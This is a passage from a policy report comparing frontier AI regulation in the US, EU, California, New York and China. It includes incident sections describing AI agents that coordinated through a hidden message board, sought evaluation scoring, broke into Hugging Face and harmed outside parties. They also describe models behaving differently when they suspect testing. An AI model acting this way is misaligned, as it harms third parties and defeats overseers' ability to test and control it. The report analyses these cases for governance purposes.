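Companies may still feel obliged to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That could work well with firms that sell to the Pentagon, but it gives the government no leverage over those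 that don't, including Chinese developers, whose models Americans can download.

The order is also limited to hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet the order's test, although the EU and state laws would require its developer to consider the pathogen risk.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process with developers. The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, and on 4 August it briefed a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It told them it would not publish the framework. Attendees could not photograph it, so they have to rely largely on memory.

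Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning the developer does not release its parameters. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the government and the company keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, and they asked for versions as close to release as possible.

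The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models. The exclusion does spare open developers a review that might have delayed them, and a voluntary process would not have covered Chinese laboratories anyway.

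Smaller companies complain that the secrecy favours the largest ones. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs".

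This could happen in two ways. A company that knows the process can plan its launch around the review, while one that doesn't may stay out because it cannot judge what it would be agreeing to. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported this worry from within the industry. Customers may also come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported both this fear and the opposite view, that companies outside the framework benefit because they face fewer obstacles as they try to catch up. Which effect is larger will depend on whether buyers, especially federal agencies, start to ask for a review, and nobody has shown that they do.

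The administration has said little in reply. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. The official also said the White House need not "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified. The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons.

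Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on questions it knew, and a foreign government could learn what American officials fear. But these reasons do not justify keeping a small laboratory from knowing whom to call, how long a review takes or who will see its model. The letter's signatories accepted that the government might withhold some parts and asked for the standards and procedures. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two senators had asked about the industry's influence on it.

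### The break-in that happened during testing

All these regimes tie most of their duties to a model's release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At least some of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

According to Nolan's summary, which is based on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, the incident began in early May, when agents struggling with their tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used the board, and that about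 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

A duty to test the model before release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was already testing it. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report were not yet due because the model had not been released. If the White House process had existed by then, it would also have started late, since it applies to models that are nearly ready to launch.

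Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside firm, misconfigured a test and left the model with internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

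Those two cases show that outside testing does not remove the danger, since one tester was a private contractor and the other a government. A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack, often with its safeguards off, so the test can do harm that an ordinary user of the released product could not. Biologists handle a similar problem by regulating the laboratory as well as the medicine it produces. For AI, this would mean requiring, before such a test begins, isolation from the internet, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agents.

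### Which laws reach internal use

California's definition of deployment covers only making a model available to others, and it excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. But a large developer's published framework must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's frameworks must also cover this risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

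SB 53 was therefore in force and relevant when the agents attacked. OpenAI had to have a policy on internal risks and follow it, although it could set its own standard. The summaries are confidential, and a company that sent them quarterly could have sent one in June and the next in September, before and after the break-in.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) states that the state laws do not capture what happened at Hugging Face. Three of the four categories in California's definition require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the agents' hidden cooperation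 fits, because OpenAI was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would evade its controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents left notes in its own repository, which suggests they were not trying to deceive it. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the Los Angeles Times reported, but no court has settled how far this definition reaches.

It is unclear how far the EU's duties apply before a model goes on the market. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research and testing before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and companies that signed the Code promised to manage risk throughout a model's life. The Code also requires an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model. On a strict reading of Article 2, a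 break-in by a model that was never on the market in Europe might not be covered. However, it is hard to argue that an attack on a real company's servers did not take place in real-world conditions.

| Rule | What must exist by release | Who outside the company sees it | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Framework and Model Report | The AI Office, and usually independent evaluators | Partly covered, with unclear limits |
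| California's SB 53 | Published framework and transparency report | The public, with redactions | Covered by the framework and confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, plus a statement of ownership | The public, with the ownership statement going to the regulator | Covered as in California |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing | The government, if the developer agrees | Limited staff access during a voluntary review |

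Extending full pre-release duties to every internal version would be expensive. Developers produce many experimental versions of a model, and most are neither dangerous nor connected to anything important. A narrower trigger would make more sense. A law could require a developer to show that its containment works before it runs agents with hacking tools, or before it lets a new model work unsupervised on its own computers. SB 53 moves in this direction by requiring a company to explain how it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but the company sets its own rules for that decision.

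### What testing before release can miss

Even a well-contained test can't catch everything, most obviously because its time is limited. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of hacking tasks and compare the scores with earlier models, but it may be too short to find out what a large group of agents can do together. In the OpenAI case, about two months passed between the first notes in early May and the attack in July. A reviewer who had the model for 30 days from early May could have seen agents leaving each other messages, but not the break-in.

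Testing nearly finished models, as the government prefers, lets officials examine what customers will actually get. But if officials find a serious problem in the last month, the developer has little time to retrain the model, though it can add a filter or delay the launch. Testing an early version leaves more time for repairs, but later training may change the model so much that the results no longer apply. Testing an early version briefly and a nearly finished one for longer would reduce both problems, but it would take more than 30 days.

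A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have recognised that they were being scored, since they searched for the scoring method. The UK institute later replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone therefore doesn't show whether these models are safer or behave well because they suspect a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a fully realistic hacking test needs real targets, which is how the institute's models came to harm outsiders.

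Even if a model doesn't detect that it is being tested, a clean result can hide a low failure rate, as with the payslip reader. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 runs has about a three in four chance of missing it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily.

People also find new abilities in models that have not changed, for example by connecting them to better tools, giving them more time to work or having hundreds of copies cooperate. California requires a new transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so discovering a new ability in an old model does not trigger one. The June order has no step after release. The EU's Code is better designed for this because signatories must update the Model Report when they have reason to think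 its conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

Because of these gaps, a test that finds a dangerous ability is much more informative than one that doesn't. If a model fails to break into a well-defended system during a review, it may lack the ability, or the reviewers may not have found the right way to draw it out. If it does break in, it clearly has the ability, and the companies and utilities at risk can start to repair the weaknesses it used before attackers have the same tool. The order's early access for trusted partners helps make these early repairs possible, and it is worth having even if the reviewers miss a good deal.

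## Who can block a release

If government reviewers find that an unreleased model can break into a power company's computers, they can tell the developer under the voluntary US framework, but they cannot stop the release. Other laws and bills give officials more power, at one of four levels.

| Power | What the company needs before release | What happens if officials do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
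| Filing | A document it sends or publishes | The release goes ahead | The EU's Model Report |
| Self-issued certificate | Its own assessment and declaration | The release goes ahead | The CE mark on a hiring tool |
| Stop order | Nothing extra | The release goes ahead | An EU order to withdraw a dangerous system |
| Permit | The authority's consent | The release waits | US clearance of a medical device |

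The difference between stop orders and permits matters most when an agency has too few staff. An understaffed agency will miss dangerous products if it relies on stop orders and delay useful ones if it issues permits.

The EU combines several of these powers. A provider certifies its own hiring tool, but a market surveillance authority can later order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority can also act against a dangerous tool that meets every requirement of the AI Act. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model but, like the authority, it can act only after an official discovers the problem.

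The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires a federal test before release but does not let the tester block the model. If the tester misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement will be effective only if the agency can test every model on time.

### China's registration of public AI services

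China has required permits for public chatbots since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register. The company may not launch such a service until the authorities have accepted the registration, so in practice the registration is a permit, although the Chinese term for it, *bei'an*, means putting something on file.

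The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also question the model themselves before the national office decides.

A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, tells companies how to do the assessment. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version includes these tests:

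- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and social content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable medical information. The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, because without it a model that refused every question about history would look safe. But a model can pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to a tenth of the questions, and the document sets no pass mark for its ability to hack or to help someone make a weapon.

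The measures set no deadline for the decision. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, when it was among the first services to receive approval. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, 2024) that the company failed at first for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

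The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A company that builds an application on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure, and 105 applications were registered this way in 2024. The model's developer therefore bears most of the burden, and the many companies that build on the model do not have to repeat the tests.

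The Chinese system shows that a government can run a permit system for hundreds of AI services, but it is much weaker evidence that a permit could prevent catastrophes. Officials can quickly judge whether an answer breaks a political rule, whereas finding out whether a model can design a pathogen takes specialists and perhaps laboratory work. China's measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not have applied to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents were still being tested. A US agency that judged chatbots by their political answers would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

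### How the FDA clears medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised AI-enabled medical devices since 1995. Most of them help doctors read scans. A manufacturer needs the agency's authorisation before it sells such a device, and it applies through one of three main routes.

| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer must show | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
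| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market | It is as safe and effective as that device | 90 days |
| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel |

The targets exclude the time a manufacturer takes to answer the agency's questions. Well over 90% of AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, which often requires no new study of patients. For example, a company whose program flags possible strokes on brain scans can compare it with an older program that does the same. The comparison is quick, but it is only as reliable as the evidence for the older program, which may itself have reached the market the same way.

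By July 2025 the FDA's public list contained 1,247 AI-enabled devices. The agency has therefore been able to permit many AI products, but these devices have a stated medical purpose, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* for updates in their FDA applications. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

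The maker of the stroke program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the retrained version to find at least as many strokes in a fixed set of scans as the current version, with no more false alarms. If the retrained version fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker needs a new application if it wants the program to find tumours too. The EU's AI Act also lets providers describe changes in advance, but for most high-risk uses the provider approves its own plan.

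### What happened after clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (about 6%) in 182 events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial.

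The early recalls suggest that the review missed faults that soon became apparent in use. But the 43% figure partly reflects the age of the devices. The FDA had authorised many of them only recently, and a device authorised in 2023 could not have had a recall in its third year by the end of 2024. A recall also does not mean that a patient was hurt, and it may require only a software correction. The study did not compare these devices with similar ones sold without review, so it cannot show how many faults the FDA prevented.

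For *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues searched for published clinical tests of 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022. They found none for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients the device is used on. Manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished results, so the missing papers do not prove that the devices were never tested. But without published tests, a hospital often cannot check the evidence before buying a device.

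These studies are more a reason to demand better evidence than to abolish permits. The FDA could require a test on patients from several hospitals before clearance, or clear a device on condition that the manufacturer completes such a test within a year. The second option would get useful devices to patients sooner, but if the results were poor or never arrived, the agency would have to withdraw a device that doctors already rely on.

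### The American bills of 2026

No US agency has a comparable permit power over frontier models. Congress had passed none of the 2026 proposals by early December, and any bill it does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The most detailed proposals came from two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. They published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, much as California requires. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that these companies would have to follow their frameworks, submit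 to outside audits and face penalties or injunctions if they broke the rules. A judge could use an injunction to force a company to comply. The draft also makes referrals mandatory when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft's preemption clause drew the most opposition. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, although they could still have regulated the model's use. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

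Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan later announced a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, 19 November). The provisions described here are from the July bill and may change in the revision.

### How an emergency order would work

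The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in every tier have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A *large* developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a *very large* developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The bill would require large developers to publish a framework, hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it, and register with the Commerce Department. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration on safety grounds.

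Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The verifier could examine unredacted records and the company's internal use of models. A company could release a new model between reports without the verifier's approval, but the verifier would have to report within seven days if it found that the model invalidated its earlier conclusions.

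If the verifier finds the precautions inadequate, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill does not require the company to follow the verifier's recommendations, but the department's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. The department could also demand another assessment at any time.

The secretary of commerce can stop a model from any frontier developer, including one with no revenue. A verifier that concludes a model poses an *imminent catastrophic risk* must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then restrict or suspend the model's release, its development or the company's own use of it. Normally the company first gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary may skip this step if the danger is too urgent. From then on, the longest possible timetable is as follows.

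| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the company made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the secretary renews it on new findings |

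At the hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. But the secretary also appoints the hearing officer and makes the decision. No court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except to decide whether the law is constitutional. If the secretary never issues a final order, a company could lose more than six weeks of business without a judge ever examining the reasons.

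A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case quickly. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judges may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so they would not redo the technical assessment. This arrangement favours speed over protection for the company, which is reasonable for a danger that could kill many people within days. The short time limits and the ban on repeating a provisional order on the same facts reduce the harm from a mistaken order.

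Much depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk, much as California's SB 53 does, as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Read literally, the bill requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster itself is not close. A model that can already give a novice expert-level help with a pathogen might therefore count as an imminent risk before anyone tries to use it that way. A company would probably argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, and the courts would have to decide.

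The bill sets a much higher threshold for an order than for a report, as the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows. The bill counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the June draft allowed 15 days and that three of the four kinds of incident in the new bill require no harm. To order the agents stopped, however, the secretary would have had to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

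The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised bans under other laws. But if the procedure proved too slow or its definitions too narrow, officials could not use another power for the same purpose.

### What states could still do

The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development in general, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower and has no expiry date. It would preempt state laws that require developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. It would also prevent states from requiring their own approval before a model's release, so a state could not create a permit system even if the federal government never used its power.

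The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill's wording is less clear. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether an existing duty counts as new.

States could still regulate employers, landlords and other deployers of AI, protect children, and apply general laws on fraud or discrimination. New York City's audits of hiring tools and most of Colorado's new law would therefore probably survive, because neither is about catastrophic risk.

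In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the act's preemption clause and objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The July text lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but a company can break the rules without causing one, and its employees are the people most likely to know when it does.

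### The Senate and Anthropic's draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on plans for a bill that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would have a *duty of care*, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws.

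The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges". A duty of care could cover dangers that no test has been written for, but a company could not know in advance which precautions were enough. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least tell the company what they considered missing.

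Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six principles she published on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Her staff suggested that national-security experts test whether models help with weapons and that private specialists test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework leaves enforcement open, so it is not yet clear whether a failed test could block a release.

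AI companies also tried to influence the enforcement power. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block or delay dangerous models. The news service Newsquawk, citing sources in Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic at one point put an agreement among the three senators on hold. The company wanted companies' risks disclosed publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing injunction power.

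A confidential bill that Anthropic had sent to congressional offices leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 sets. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Anthropic's June framework had also listed AI that speeds up AI development. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results.

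The newsletter writer BagheeraAltered notes in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) that a federal judge would have to order the stop. This protects companies more than the FRONTIER Act's procedure does, because an independent person examines the evidence before the order takes effect. However, the model may remain available while lawyers argue the case. A law could avoid most of this delay by letting officials impose a stop for a few days while a judge reviews it.

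In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answered that legislators would treat the draft as what the company was asking for. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill.

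| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | What they must show | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside auditors | A court | A violation of the act | In the court case |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | The secretary of commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing at the department, then federal court |
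| Senate talks | Undecided | The government | That the model is unsafe, with no published definition | Federal court |
| Cantwell's framework | The government and outside groups | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A federal judge | An imminent risk from one of three causes | Before the judge |

Two other bills would give this power to other bodies. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system. Developers would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, since an order to stop might otherwise be useless. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update) covers an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley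 and Richard Blumenthal. It comes closest of all these bills to requiring a permit, because developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

### An FDA for AI?

People who want frontier models to require a permit often point to the FDA's approval of medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term *approval regulation* for a system in which a company must run experiments to a required standard and the government decides whether to license the product, based partly on the results.

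A drug company first tests safety and dosage in a small group of people, then looks for signs of a benefit in a few hundred patients, and usually confirms the benefit in large randomised trials. It agrees with the FDA beforehand on an *endpoint*, the result that will count as success, such as fewer deaths within five years. The product is a defined substance at a defined dose, so the pills on sale are the same as those in the trial.

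Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI fits this model badly in several ways. The product is hard to define because developers update a model, customers retrain it, and other companies connect it to new tools. Regulators also may not know what could go wrong, let alone how likely it is, so they cannot easily choose an endpoint. A trial of a few thousand people, for example, could not establish that a model causes no catastrophe.

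A model can also help one user attack thousands of people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, and volunteers in a drug trial have accepted the danger. Many organisations share the work on a model, so an agency that licenses the developer may miss a danger that another company introduces later.

The FDA already authorises medical device software that changes, by approving the limits of the changes in advance. This partly addresses the objection about a changing product. An AI agency could do the same for a model's routine updates and require a new application if the developer released the model's parameters or gave it access to new kinds of tools. These rules would not control what customers do with an open model after downloading it, so the agency would have to judge such a model by what others could turn it into.

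The lack of an endpoint is more serious, but it does not affect every danger equally. To test whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology, researchers can run something close to a drug trial, in which they randomly give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on a harmless substitute task. Nobody has a similar test for whether thousands of cooperating agents might escape their developer's control. A permit limited to dangers with a reasonable test would be easier to defend than one that requires an agency to certify a model as safe in general.

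Supporters can also point out that the FDA's requirements grew in stages. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness only in 1962, and the demand for evidence helped create the methods for producing it. Carpenter and Ezell themselves think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the problems. But an agency that starts before it has good tests may fall back on paperwork, which large companies can produce most easily.

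### Admitting the harmful and delaying the useful

An authority that issues permits can mistakenly admit a harmful product or keep out a useful one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. When an agency holds up a good drug, the patients who die waiting usually never learn that it could have saved them. Officials therefore get more blame for approving a harmful product than for holding up a useful one, which gives them a reason to be overcautious.

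How strict regulators should be depends on the stakes. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated this for cancer drugs in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. They found that accepting a chance of about 24% to 28% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, because those patients have little to lose. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%.

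The same trade-off applies to AI, though nobody yet knows the real numbers. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. On average, the agency blocks 1.6 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so three quarters of the models it blocks are safe. If each dangerous release would do $10 billion of damage, the test prevents $16 billion of damage. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the test is worth using as long as a wrongful block costs less than about $3.3 billion ($16 billion divided by 4.9).

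A wrongful block usually does much less harm if it lasts two weeks rather than a year, so a quick appeal makes a cautious test easier to justify. But a delay can harm the public as well as reduce the company's sales. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help hospitals and power companies repair them, and if a foreign rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the delay leaves them without the tool while attackers have one. Early access for defenders would reduce this harm.

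Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can take them back, so a stop order after release comes too late. The case for requiring a permit before release is therefore strongest for open models with dangerous abilities, although a mistaken refusal would also deprive researchers and small companies of a model they could run and modify themselves.

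## Penalties, other pressure and the record of compliance

Authorities will rarely order a company to stop a release. More often, a company weighs the cost of complying with a duty against the risk of a fine, a lawsuit, or the loss of a government contract or insurance cover. It also considers how likely anyone is to notice if it doesn't comply.

### Fines and inspections

The AI Act sets maximum fines, and the authorities decide the amount in each case.

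| Violation | Maximum fine for most companies, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false information about a system | €7.5 million or 1% |

For violations involving AI systems, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The maximum fine rises steeply above that size. A loan software vendor with €40 million in turnover risks at most €1.2 million for breaking the high-risk duties, while one with €160 million, just too large for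 the relief, risks up to €15 million.

The AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model directly or through outside experts, and ask for the source code. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the safety duties, so it gains little by hiding a problem. The fine is 3% of annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. The omnibus also clarified the office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site when it supervises their AI systems, according to Orrick. If the office finds a violation, it can make the company pay for the investigation.

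Colorado's new law carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the state's consumer-protection law, each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so a landlord who failed to notify 500 applicants could in theory owe $10 million. In practice, most first offenders will pay nothing if they correct the violation within the 60-day grace period. A company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly gets no grace period. The exception for knowing violations gives careless companies some reason to avoid asking their lawyers whether the law covers their software.

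### What buyers and insurers can demand

Governments can also use their purchasing to put pressure on providers. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued purchasing rules for AI in memorandum M-25-22. Contracts for high-impact systems must give the agency what it needs to test and monitor them. A vendor that cannot supply this loses the sale, and no investigator has to prove a violation. But the rules only affect vendors that want federal business, and a product can meet a buyer's paperwork requirements without being much safer.

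Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A vendor chooses how open its product is to checks and how much it does to reduce harm. The buyer requires a minimum of openness and can monitor the product after buying it. The vendor provides exactly that minimum, because more openness would cost money and make it easier to penalise. Its effort to reduce harm then depends on the expected penalty:

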